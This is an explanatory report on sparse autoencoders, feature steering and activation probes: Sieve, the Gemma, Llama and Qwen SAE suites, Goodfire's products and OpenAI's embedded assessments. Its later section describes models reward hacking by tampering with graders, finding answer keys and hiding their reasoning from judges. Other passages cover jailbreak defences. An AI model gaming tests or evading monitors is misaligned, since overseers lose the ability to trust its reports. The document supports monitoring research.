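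### Sieve: steering only when a feature is active

The clearest success for feature steering came from a problem at Benchify, a company that used language models to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to find bugs. Benchify wanted the tests to avoid regular expressions, or regexes, which are compact patterns for matching text, because tests with ordinary string functions were less likely to raise false alarms. But the model kept writing regexes. According to *Sam Marks's Shortform*, the company had already tried better prompts and had asked a second model to rewrite the answers. The instructions were long, and whenever a change to the prompt fixed the regexes, the model began to break some other rule.

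Tilde Research's *Sieve*, a collaboration with the researcher Adam Karvonen published in December 2024, used SAE features both to detect regexes and to suppress them. The important step was to make the steering conditional. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. Conditional steering first checks whether the feature is active:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + a\,d_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

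Here $\theta$ is a threshold and $a$ is the strength, which is negative when the aim is to suppress something. In the earlier example of the boiled eggs, the "questions" feature had the value 2 on the last token. With $\theta = 1$ and $a = -2$, the activation there changes from $(4,\ 4.2,\ 1.6,\ 0.1)$ to $(4,\ 3,\ 0,\ 0.1)$. Nothing changes on a token where the feature is zero. Constant steering would subtract $2d_7$ there too, pushing the activation towards values that the model may never have produced by itself.

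One version of the code makes this decision at each token, and another makes it once for the whole input. Clamping a feature to zero has a similar effect without an explicit check, because an inactive feature has no contribution to remove.

Sieve compared these methods with constant SAE steering, contrastive vectors and linear probes trained on labelled examples, using a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It used each method to generate code, 200 pieces at a time, over a range of strengths, and ran MMLU to check for damage to other abilities. Tilde Research reports that the SAE methods were Pareto dominant, meaning that no rival offered a better trade-off between removing the unwanted behaviour and preserving other abilities.

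For Gemma, the team used an existing SAE from Gemma Scope. For Llama, Tilde Research trained new ones on a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions, which took about nine hours on an A100. The usual objection that SAEs take a lot of compute to train applies much less to a narrow task like this on a small model.

Marks gives two reasons for the result. First, it was hard to assemble code examples that differed only in their use of regexes, so the probes learned from poor data. Second, steering with the feature had fewer side effects than the alternatives. He is wary of both explanations. He thinks good examples for this task would be tedious but not impossible to make, and he puts the chance that the team was unlucky with its probes at about 30%. He is more surprised that a feature could give finer control than a prompt. He guesses that prompts would not have this problem with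 larger models, which follow long instructions better.

Sieve did not test another, simpler method, which is to detect regexes with a few lines of ordinary code, discard any block that contains one, and have the model try again. The number of attempts depends on how often the model breaks the rules. With one rule that it breaks 10% of the time, the method needs about 1.1 attempts per acceptable answer. With 20 such rules, it needs about 8.2 if the violations are independent. For Benchify's single hard-to-enforce rule, this method would probably have been competitive unless the model used regexes in nearly every answer. Benchify had other priorities and did not put Sieve into production at the time.

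### Which tasks suit a feature

AxBench and Sieve test steering on different kinds of tasks. In AxBench, the model has to mention baseball in answers to unrelated questions. No point in the text is a natural place to start steering, so the method has to disturb every answer, and the judge lowers its score for any loss of fluency. Prompting is very good at this kind of task. In Sieve, the model has to stop doing one thing that it does at identifiable points, so steering can leave most of the text alone. The Sieve team also knew before it began that prompts had failed.

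Limiting steering to the inputs that need it seems to matter a great deal. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* amplified features involved in refusing unsafe requests. This made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, in both single messages and longer conversations, but lowered its performance on several benchmarks, even when the input was safe. Steering only on suspicious requests might avoid much of this loss, if the trigger rarely misfired. This would not require an SAE, since a probe on raw activations could decide when to steer and a contrastive vector could do the steering. An SAE feature is convenient because it includes both an encoder for detection and a direction for steering.

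It is less clear whether features help when labelled data is scarce. Marks's explanation of Sieve implies that they do, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no average benefit for SAE probes on small or badly labelled training sets. Both could be right if Benchify had a different problem. The regex examples may have taught the probe the wrong distinction, in which case more examples would not have helped. Benchify is only one case, however, so the evidence is limited.

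Slightly broader evidence supports steering with features when other behaviour must stay unchanged. *CorrSteer* (2025) selects features whose activity as the model writes correlates with success at the task. It reports gains of 3.3% on MMLU and 27.1% on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, with half the side effects of fine-tuning. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) looked for features that change when a harmful request is wrapped in a jailbreak, a text meant to get past the model's safety training. They then shifted those features while the model ran. Across four models and twelve attacks, this gave a trade-off between safety and usefulness comparable to or better than existing defences. They had plenty of paired examples, which they could equally well have used to make a contrastive vector, so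 scarce data doesn't explain any advantage features have there. The advantage more likely comes from confining the change to a few features.

These results do not make feature steering a general substitute for prompting. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* said that steering could be significantly more powerful than prompting or fine-tuning, but the company has since deprecated the interface that the piece promoted. The best remaining candidates for steering are behaviours that a model persists in despite instructions and that ordinary code cannot recognise. Regex use meets only the first condition, because ordinary code can recognise a regex.

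## Open releases for Gemma, Llama and other models

Several of these experiments, including AxBench and part of Sieve, used SAEs that others had trained. Without free SAEs, much of the work on features would probably have stayed inside the companies that could afford to train their own.

### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Gemma 2, in July 2024. It covers every layer of the 2B and 9B models and three layers of the 27B model. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately and contains the neurons. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of both parts and on the residual stream. The main release has more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. The full set, which includes versions with different levels of sparsity,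 has more than 2,000 SAEs. The licence allows any use, including commercial, as long as the user credits the source.

Much of the cost came from handling activations. Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 activations per token, each taking four bytes, and most of the SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens. Storing these activations takes about 100 tebibytes for one site in one layer, and about 17 pebibytes for all the sites and layers of the two smaller models. Lieberum and colleagues kept everything on disk because recomputing the activations would have cost at least ten times as much as storing them for weeks. Training the SAEs used about 15% as much compute as they say Google had spent on training Gemma 2 9B. A single SAE for a narrow task can be cheap, as Tilde Research's nine-hour training run for Sieve shows, but few university labs could pay for hundreds of them.

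### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Before Gemma Scope, the Google DeepMind interpretability team's two main goals were to train SAEs on larger models and to study how SAEs work. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving this research lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had looked for a practical task on which SAEs would beat a method that needs less compute, and chose detecting harmful requests, some disguised by jailbreaks.

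The researchers expected SAE probes with only a few features to work well on unfamiliar data, because such probes are less able to fit accidental patterns. They trained probes to detect harmful requests in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using one set of requests and jailbreaks, then tested them on another. A raw-activation probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar set, with an AUROC of 0.999. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one.) No single feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the raw-activation probe on the unfamiliar set. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The SAEs were partly responsible, since a probe trained on their reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations.

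Features did help expose flaws in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless requests included questions. A probe could therefore have scored well by learning punctuation. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which made the raw-activation probe's result more trustworthy and probably better. They accept that simpler methods might have found the same flaws, as Kantamneni and colleagues showed for other datasets.

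Smith and colleagues say this experiment alone would not have changed their plans. They also considered negative results from other groups, including AxBench and Kantamneni and colleagues' probing study, and the lack of clear successes. The few successes that included a proper comparison mostly involved simple concepts such as regexes. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and that researchers had probably over-invested in them, but they still thought SAEs would be useful for exploring puzzling model behaviour.

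### Gemma Scope 2

Nine months later, in December 2025, the same team released a much larger suite. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges the change of priorities and says the team still hopes the suite will be useful to others. The release is consistent with the March decision, which was mainly about research to improve SAEs. McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about new SAE designs than about using SAEs to debug strange behaviour and trace computations through a model. They were also encouraged by outsiders' research with the first suite. A big company can train SAEs once so that other groups don't have to, even if its own researchers now have other priorities.

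Gemma Scope 2 covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. According to McDougall and colleagues, the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and training over a trillion parameters. Every layer has SAEs at the same three sites as before, with widths of 16,000 and 262,000 and target L0s of 10 and 100. Four layers in each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, have a wider selection of SAEs, with target L0s of 10, 50 and 150 and up to a million features for those on the residual stream.

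Some of the changes in training come from the March 2025 work, in which Smith and colleagues found that SAEs tend to learn features that are active on a large share of tokens and often make little sense, and tested a penalty that suppresses them. McDougall and colleagues used a similar penalty to eliminate every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. They also followed Smith and colleagues' recommendation to train the chat versions by starting from the base model's SAEs and continuing on conversations that included Gemma's own replies.

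Another change, the Matryoshka loss, is meant to reduce feature absorption. It puts the features in order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full SAE. If $\hat{h}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, the reconstruction part of the loss becomes

$$\sum_{m} \lVert h - \hat{h}_{1:m} \rVert^2$$

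with one term for each group size. Suppose an ordinary SAE has a feature for cooking and another for boiled eggs. On a sentence about boiled eggs, it can save an active feature by letting the egg feature represent cooking as well. The cooking feature then has an arbitrary exception. In a Matryoshka SAE, cooking would probably be in an early group and boiled eggs in a later one. The early group has to reconstruct the sentence without the egg feature, so the cooking feature needs to be active. Google's public announcement says that this technique "resolves certain flaws" in the first suite, while the researchers' own post says only that it helps to reduce absorption.

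The suite also includes transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. An SAE reconstructs the activations it reads, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + W_{skip}\,x + b$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, $\hat{y}$ the predicted output and $z$ the vector of feature values. Only the "skip" versions have the middle term, which handles any part of the MLP's computation that is a simple linear map. Transcoders make it easier to trace circuits, the chains of features through which a model gets from its input to its answer. If the attention patterns are held fixed, the direct effect of a transcoder feature on a later one is linear and therefore easy to calculate. The two smallest models also have cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the output of many layers. Their number of parameters grows with the square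 of the number of layers, so they need much more compute and memory for large models.

### Choosing and loading an SAE

Someone who wants the chat version of Gemma 3 4B to flatter users less could start with the residual stream, which *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends for steering and for finding features connected to a behaviour. The files are on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and data, with a folder for each location in the model. The recommended width of 262,000 (which some of the documentation calls 256k, counting in units of 1,024) is available at every layer. The recommended L0 of 30 to 60, labelled "medium", is available only at the four selected layers, which in this model are 9, 17, 22 and 29.

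The announcement says that these settings should suit most people but gives no reasons. The width is fairly easy to justify, because wider SAEs have room for rarer and more specific concepts, and McDougall and colleagues found that they reconstruct activations better without making features much harder to interpret. But they found the same for higher L0, which would favour the large setting over the medium one. Medium is probably a compromise that leaves fewer active features to look through on each token. The advice is not firm, since the instructions for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* recommend a width of either 64k or 256k. The start-up Goodfire reports from its own experience that SAEs narrower and sparser than usual are better for steering, but probably worse for classification. A user with enough time could try more than one setting.

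For tracing circuits, the announcement recommends skip transcoders from every layer, often with a width of only 16,000 to limit compute and memory. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers with 2,560 activations each, so a full set of transcoders with a width of 262,000 has about 46 billion parameters, over ten times as many as the model itself. A set with a width of 16,000 has about 3 billion.

SAELens, an open-source Python library, loads the SAEs. The user installs it with one command, then specifies a release and an SAE by name. The SAE's name includes its layer, width and L0 band. The library downloads the file and returns an SAE that can encode and reconstruct activations. The same commands work for SAEs from different developers, so researchers don't have to write new code for every release.

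Neuronpedia helps the user find a feature for flattery among the 262,000. It gives each feature a page with its label, the texts that activate it most and a list of similar features. Users can search the labels, or enter a sentence to see which features it activates. For example, feature 34001 in a Llama model has the label "release of versions and dates", which a small Gemini model wrote. The examples on its page come from 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. A feature that is active once in a million tokens would probably have only one or two examples in that sample, too few for a reliable label. Neuronpedia has also updated its labels for the first Gemma Scope, so it is safer to cite a feature by number than by label.

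### Llama and DeepSeek R1

The nearest equivalent for Llama is Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. It has 256 SAEs and transcoders, with 32,000 or 128,000 features each, covering every layer of the base Llama 3.1 8B model. Users can search it on Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope* page.

Goodfire released only one SAE for each of two Llama chat models. *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19* covers layer 19 and has an L0 of 91, and *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* covers layer 50 and has an L0 of 121. Both came from Ember, the company's commercial steering service, and Goodfire trained them on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. Someone interested in chat behaviour may therefore get more from one of them than from a complete set of SAEs for a base model. But Goodfire removed features it considered harmful, mostly ones about graphic descriptions of crime,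 so the SAEs lack some of the features most relevant to detecting such content. Together with dead features, the removed features made up about 30% of the smaller model's SAE and 3.5% of the larger one's.

In 2025 Goodfire released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It trained one on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. Few independent researchers can run a model this large, so Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* comes with databases of the texts that activate each feature most. Researchers can use the databases to study the features without running R1, but not to steer the model.

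R1 also responded to steering in unusual ways. Steering failed if it began with the first token of the model's reasoning and worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Goodfire suspects that such openings were so common in R1's training that the model treats them as part of the prompt. When the researchers turned some features up too far, R1 went back to its normal behaviour before becoming incoherent. Because of these effects, steering settings from ordinary chat models may not carry over to reasoning models, though Goodfire has not studied either effect systematically.

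Some of Goodfire's researchers now doubt that interpreting a model requires a second network such as an SAE. In an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition and can study a model's own neurons directly. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that MLP neurons in language models are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do. If this holds up, researchers could interpret a new open model without waiting for anyone to release SAEs for it.

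### Qwen and other releases in 2026

Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops Qwen, made the largest release of 2026 for a new family of models. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with between 1.7 and 35 billion parameters. All the SAEs read the residual stream and use TopK with $k$ set to 50 or 100. Six of the seven models are base versions. A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added SAEs for chat versions of Qwen3, trained on public text so that others can repeat the work.

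| Suite | Models | Version | Sites | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Mostly base | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Google's own |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Base | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Public |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Base and chat | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Google's own, plus public chat prompts |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | Mostly base | Residual stream | Alibaba's own |
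| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Qwen3 | Chat | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Public |

Google's newer Gemma 4 has had less attention. Neuronpedia's *Gemma 4 SAEs* (2026) offers a Matryoshka SAE, made by Decode Research, with 65,000 features for layer 21 of one small model. Researchers whose model has no public SAE must train their own. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trained SAEs for the 0.6-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Qwen-Scope, which came out four months later, includes neither size.

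Alibaba's team went further than the other developers in testing practical uses of its own suite. Qwen models occasionally switch to Chinese when answering in another language. Deng and colleagues found features for particular languages and added a penalty during fine-tuning whenever the wrong one became unusually active. In one set of tests on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, this cut the share of answers with unwanted Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22%, compared with 0.53% for the best rival method. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the results were nearly the same, at 0.66% with the penalty and 0.70% with the best rival method.

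They also used features to choose what safety training data to write. They looked for safety-related features that the existing examples never activated, then had a language model write new examples to activate them. Training on 4,000 real and 4,000 new examples gave a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 71.75% for 8,000 real examples and 72% when the new examples were written without using features. This is one of the better-controlled results for SAEs, but the whole improvement came from refusing fewer harmless requests. Attacks succeeded 24% of the time, slightly more often than in either comparison.

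In another experiment, Deng and colleagues first tried to steer a model towards better answers for reinforcement learning, but this did not produce correct reasoning and tended to make the text less fluent. So they steered it towards bad answers, which the model would learn to avoid. When they added one endlessly repetitive answer to each group of normal ones, the model learned to stop repeating itself much faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning. They did not test whether repetitive text generated by a few lines of code would have worked as well.

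Their toxicity filter flags a text if any of a handful of features is active anywhere in it. In English, it scored above 0.90 on F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. With only about 400 labelled examples per language, it did nearly as well as with 4,000. The team presents this as a reason to use features instead of training a classifier, but the evidence has a similar gap because they did not report how a raw-activation probe would do with the same examples. Businesses may also hesitate over the terms of use, which forbid using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities except for scientific research.

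### Who uses them

Researchers use these suites. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, published in November 2026, tests 44 SAEs from the two Gemma suites, Llama Scope and an OpenAI release for GPT-2, plus six from Qwen-Scope. Neuronpedia says it added Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B "by popular demand", in time for authors to respond to reviewers at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, used the first Gemma Scope in its teaching material and planned to switch to the second. Teams in blind audits have also used public SAEs.

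There is much less evidence of use outside research. Google lists work on hallucinations, on secret information stored in models and on training safer models as results of the first suite, but these are all research topics. Deng and colleagues also present their training methods as experiments. The licence for Gemma Scope lets companies use it without telling anyone, so some uses may never become public.

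Download counts would not show how useful the open releases are. The main Hugging Face page for Gemma Scope 2, from McDougall and colleagues, contains no SAEs and does not track downloads. Counts for the pages that hold the files would be hard to interpret, because an automated script may download the same SAE hundreds of times while a company downloads it once and uses it for a year. The number of papers using Gemma Scope would not show this either, since it would include negative results such as AxBench and the March 2025 study.

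## Commercial platforms: from feature steering to probes

Goodfire, the start-up that released SAEs for Llama and DeepSeek R1, built its first commercial product, Ember, on SAEs. Ember let developers steer a model by adjusting its features. Within fourteen months of the launch, the company had deprecated Ember's interface, and it now sells a research tool to organisations that train their own models. Its newest monitors use probes on raw activations. A company whose business is interpretability would normally keep an SAE product that customers wanted, so the change is some evidence against the commercial usefulness of SAEs, although companies also drop products for reasons unrelated to how well the technology works.

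### Ember

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a research preview, a desktop interface for reading and steering features in Llama 3 8B. In November 2024, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, made the commercial case for steering. He argued that developers can prompt a model for concise answers, but adjusting a feature lets them choose how concise. He said a company with ten kinds of customer could adjust a few features for each one instead of maintaining ten prompts, and a customer-service bot could offer bigger discounts when it detected an angry customer. Ho called steering "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning" and recommended real fine-tuning only for teaching a model new facts.

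Some of this was doubtful from the start, since developers can also ask for fifty words or two hundred in a prompt. Ho also reported that his customers preferred changing prompts and moving quickly to newer models over fine-tuning. He meant this as a point in favour of steering, but it also counts against it, because a feature belongs to one SAE trained on one model. Developers can reuse a prompt when they change models, but to keep steering they have to find or train another SAE, search its labels and tune the strengths again.

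Goodfire's Ember followed in December 2024. It gave customers access through code to two models running on Goodfire's servers, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire named as early partners Rakuten; Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour; and Haize Labs, which stress-tests AI models. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* described the larger model as, to Goodfire's knowledge, the most capable openly available model with interpretability tools.

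In Ember's launch announcement, Goodfire claimed that the platform could make a model much more resistant to jailbreaks by detecting a jailbreak pattern and only then turning up a refusal feature, with no effect on performance, speed or cost. This approach is sensible because constant refusal steering makes a model worse at harmless tasks. But Goodfire tested it with jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests. That test can measure whether the model refuses more attacks, but not how often the detector misfires on ordinary requests, which the performance claim depends on.

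The other example was a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, that classified the sentiment of financial text. It used three features of Llama 3.1 8B and reached 75% accuracy. The features were labeled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". A person can follow every step of such a classifier, and may notice that owning part of a company is neither good nor bad news, so the tree may have learned a quirk of the dataset. Goodfire suggested that feature classifiers might be faster and cheaper than prompting or fine-tuning. The announcement doesn't include the most important comparison, which is with a probe trained on raw activations.

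### Setting a feature

A developer who wanted a banking assistant to write more formally would, according to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, install a Python package, get an access key and create a "variant" of Llama 3.3 70B. A variant is a list of edits that Ember applies while the model runs, without changing its weights. She would search for "formal writing style" and set the best-matching feature to 0.5. She might also set a feature for casual writing to −0.3, as in an example from the Goodfire documentation. Because Ember accepted the same format as OpenAI's models, she could then send messages through the software she already used for them. She could also save the variant as a small text file.

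Ember's steering values usually ran from −1 to 1, so developers didn't have to find arbitrary strengths by trial and error, as Neuronpedia users do. They still had to find which value worked for their feature and prompts.

Ember gave developers who didn't know which feature to pick two alternatives to searching. Contrastive search took two sets of conversations and returned the features that distinguished them. Auto Steer needed only a short description, such as "be funny". It generated examples with and without the behaviour, found features that separated the two groups, and tuned a value for each feature. Up to the choice of features, Auto Steer's method is close to the one used to build a contrastive vector, but it produces a short list of labelled edits that a developer can read and change.

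Conditional rules were Ember's most distinctive tool. In Goodfire's example, a rule sets a feature for pirate speech to 0.4 whenever a feature for whales exceeds 0.75, so the model talks like a pirate only about whales. Tilde Research's Sieve experiment used the same idea to suppress regexes, but with one feature as both trigger and target. Ember let the trigger and target differ, and let developers combine several triggers with "and" and "or". A rule could also stop the answer midway or run the developer's own code. Running code let developers use a feature to monitor the model without steering it.

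Sprejer (2025) ran a small outside test of Auto Steer in *Mind the Coherence Gap*. The test covered ten goals, such as being professional or creative, with 30 prompts for each on both Llama models. An LLM judge rated every answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and for the target behaviour. Adding the goal in plain words to the end of the prompt worked about best overall. Auto Steer lowered coherence by roughly 0.6 points and still produced less of the behaviour than prompting did. Combining the two changed the behaviour most, with a similar loss of coherence. In one case, a model steered to be more creative kept repeating words like "ideas" and "creative" instead of telling its story.

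On the 70B model, Auto Steer scored worse on both measures than a cruder method, which searched for the ten features closest to the goal and had Llama choose three of them and their strengths. So part of the problem was probably how Auto Steer selected features. Sprejer calls the work a week-long proof of concept, and Goodfire updated its software afterwards. His results would be weak evidence on their own, but they agree with AxBench and with Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment. They also cover tone and style, the uses Ho had proposed.

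Goodfire kept looking for better uses. At a 2025 conference run by AI Engineer, an organisation for software developers, Mark Bissell of Goodfire showed a Llama model leaking an email address it should have kept private, then used Ember to inspect and steer the features involved. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* introduced Paint With Ember, in which users edit pictures by changing an image model's activations through SAE features. Features may be better suited to images than to text, because users can see at once what a feature does and may find it easier to place a shape by hand than to describe its position in words.

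### The interface closes

In February 2026 Goodfire added a note to its older posts: "Our SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." Goodfire gave no reason in the note. The nearest thing to an explanation comes from an interview that month, Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, recalled that the company had tried steering with its first API and found that it "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning". She was explaining how Goodfire chooses research projects, not why it had closed the interface, but it is reasonable to infer that this shortfall contributed to the closure.

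Deng said that her colleagues first tried SAE probes for detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data, but in many cases found that probes on raw activations did better. She still considers SAEs useful for many things, but said that their concepts were less clean and accurate than the team had expected. Bissell attributed the difficulty to the way SAEs learn. They are trained without labels, so they may not learn a feature that matches the behaviour someone wants to detect, whereas a probe can be trained directly on examples of that behaviour.

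Google DeepMind's team and Kantamneni and colleagues had reached similar conclusions on public datasets. Deng's account adds evidence from customers' problems, and it comes from a company that had sold SAE features and would have gained from the opposite result. But she gave no figures, so readers can't tell how large the differences were or how many tasks she had in mind.

Goodfire had not given up steering. In the same interview, Bissell steered Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, while it was looking for a bug in a large program. He turned up feature 43205, and within seconds the model was reasoning and reporting in Gen Z slang, though it could still use its tools. The demo shows that steering can work on a model far larger than Llama 70B, but Bissell called it hacky and fragile, and one of the hosts wondered what anyone would use it for. Deng said Goodfire wanted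 steering to do more than change a model's style. She thought that making a model a better legal reasoner, for example, would take breakthroughs in how models learn.

Bissell also recommended a paper by Goodfire researchers and others which argues that steering and prompting are closely related. Its formula uses steering experiments to predict how many examples of bad behaviour a prompt must contain to jailbreak a model. If a prompt can produce much the same behaviour as steering, then steering is harder to sell as a product. It would have to be cheaper, quicker or more difficult for a user to undo.

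### Silico

Goodfire's next product, Silico, came out in April 2026 and is for people who train models, unlike Ember, which was for people who use them. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on the customer's model, and a workspace for training and debugging. The agent might check whether a genome model relies on real biology or on an artifact of the data, or look for parts of the model that training has left undeveloped.

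In another use, predictive data debugging, researchers estimate which concepts a dataset will affect before they train on it. According to *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, Silico began as an internal tool and costs enterprise customers $1,000 per user per month. Hiring Goodfire's own researchers instead can easily cost over $1 million, enough for a year of Silico access for 83 users.

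The platform still includes SAEs but no longer depends on them. Bissell said in February that the platform Goodfire had been building supported SAE training and probing among other standard techniques. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists probes, SAEs, causal analysis (changing part of a model to see what it affects) and data attribution (tracing behaviour back to training examples) among Silico's tools. Goodfire promises on its product page to decompose a model into "interpretable features", which could come from an SAE or from one of the newer methods its researchers are developing. Silico customers buy answers about a model rather than access to features, as Ember customers did, and the agent can use whichever tool finds the answer.

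This arrangement suits the exploratory work for which Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful. An exploratory tool only has to suggest a good hypothesis now and then, which the user can test by other means, so it doesn't need to beat a probe at detection.

### Monitors for reward hacking

In September 2026 Goodfire published a method for detecting reward hacking, which is when a model earns its reward in training or testing without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the answer key, exploiting a bug or tampering with the program that grades it. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports such behaviour in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the test. The study covered three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents.

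These rates are very high, perhaps partly because the term covers many behaviours. The examples include copying a solution from memory despite an instruction to solve the problem, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. A model can reason about what the tests check without cheating.

The researchers found the signal by difference in means, the method behind contrastive vectors. If $A$ is a set of examples with cheating and $B$ a set without, the direction is

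$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's activation on example $x$. Suppose activations are four numbers long, with an average of $(2, 1, 0, 3)$ on the cheating examples and $(2, 0, 0, 1)$ on the honest ones. Then $v = (0, 1, 0, 2)$. The simplest way to use $v$ as a probe is to multiply it with a new activation, entry by entry, and add up the results. The two averages score 7 and 2, so a threshold halfway between them would be 4.5. A new activation of $(1, 2, 5, 2)$ scores 6 and raises a flag. A trained probe works the same way but learns its weights from labelled examples. No SAE is involved at any point.

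Goodfire's examples for the direction were simple, artificial pieces of code. To check that the direction represented more than a quirk of that code, the researchers read the passages of internet text that activated it most strongly. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an image model that hid information in its pictures to cheat at its task. People have long interpreted SAE features by reading the texts that activate them most, and this method works just as well on directions from other sources.

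It also has the same weakness. Both passages are about someone else's cheating, so the signal is active when a model reads about cheating and, presumably, when it cheats. Templeton and colleagues warned of this problem with deception features. A monitor that cannot distinguish the two would flag a model that was checking whether another model had cheated, a job that AI developers increasingly give to models.

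Goodfire reports that its probes detect reward hacking "quite effectively", generalize well beyond their training data, and catch cases missed by an LLM judge that reads the model's written reasoning. Catching those cases matters because models sometimes try to hide what they are doing. The result does not show that probes catch more cases overall. The judge may find others that the probes miss, in which case a developer would want both.

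A probe's usefulness also depends on its false alarm rate and on how often models cheat. If a probe catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, 95% of its flags are correct when half of all attempts are hacks, but only 15% are correct when one attempt in a hundred is. A probe that does well on benchmarks where models cheat most of the time could therefore leave staff reviewing mostly false alarms on a system that rarely cheats.

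The strongest argument for probes is cost. Goodfire calls LLM judges slow and prohibitively expensive at scale, citing an Anthropic investigation of 481 million transcripts. If each transcript had 2,000 tokens, that would be nearly a trillion tokens, and judging them at a dollar per million would cost about $960,000. A big developer could pay that once, but monitoring is continuous, and agents' transcripts can run to millions of tokens. A probe needs only a few thousand multiplications per token, and Bissell says it adds practically no delay. An SAE would cost more than a probe and much less than a judge. When the aim is to detect one known behaviour, though, the extra cost over a probe is justified only if the SAE detects it better, and Goodfire has often found that it doesn't.

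### Inside OpenAI

Probes need access to activations, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders, so the best customers for a monitor are the developers themselves. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) account of the report in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire turned the offer down.

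OpenAI and Goodfire agreed on a smaller arrangement, which OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire is one of four outside organisations that will assess OpenAI's models from within the company. It will send researchers and use its own platform to examine the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. Apollo Research, another of the four, plans two public reports on whether OpenAI's models could work against their developer. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but welcomes it.

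The agreement is stronger evidence of demand than anything from the Ember period. OpenAI has its own interpretability researchers and had already trained SAEs on GPT-4, yet it wanted Goodfire's help, and at one point it apparently wanted to acquire the whole company. But the demand was for people and a platform, and OpenAI's description of the work doesn't mention SAEs or feature steering.

### Concepts built in from the start

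Clarity, a June 2026 system from another start-up, Guide Labs, builds concepts into the model instead of extracting them afterwards. In principle, this avoids several weaknesses of SAEs. If training ties part of the model to a named concept, nobody has to guess a label later or hope that the right feature turns up. And because the model computes its answers from the concepts, no second network has to approximate its activations.

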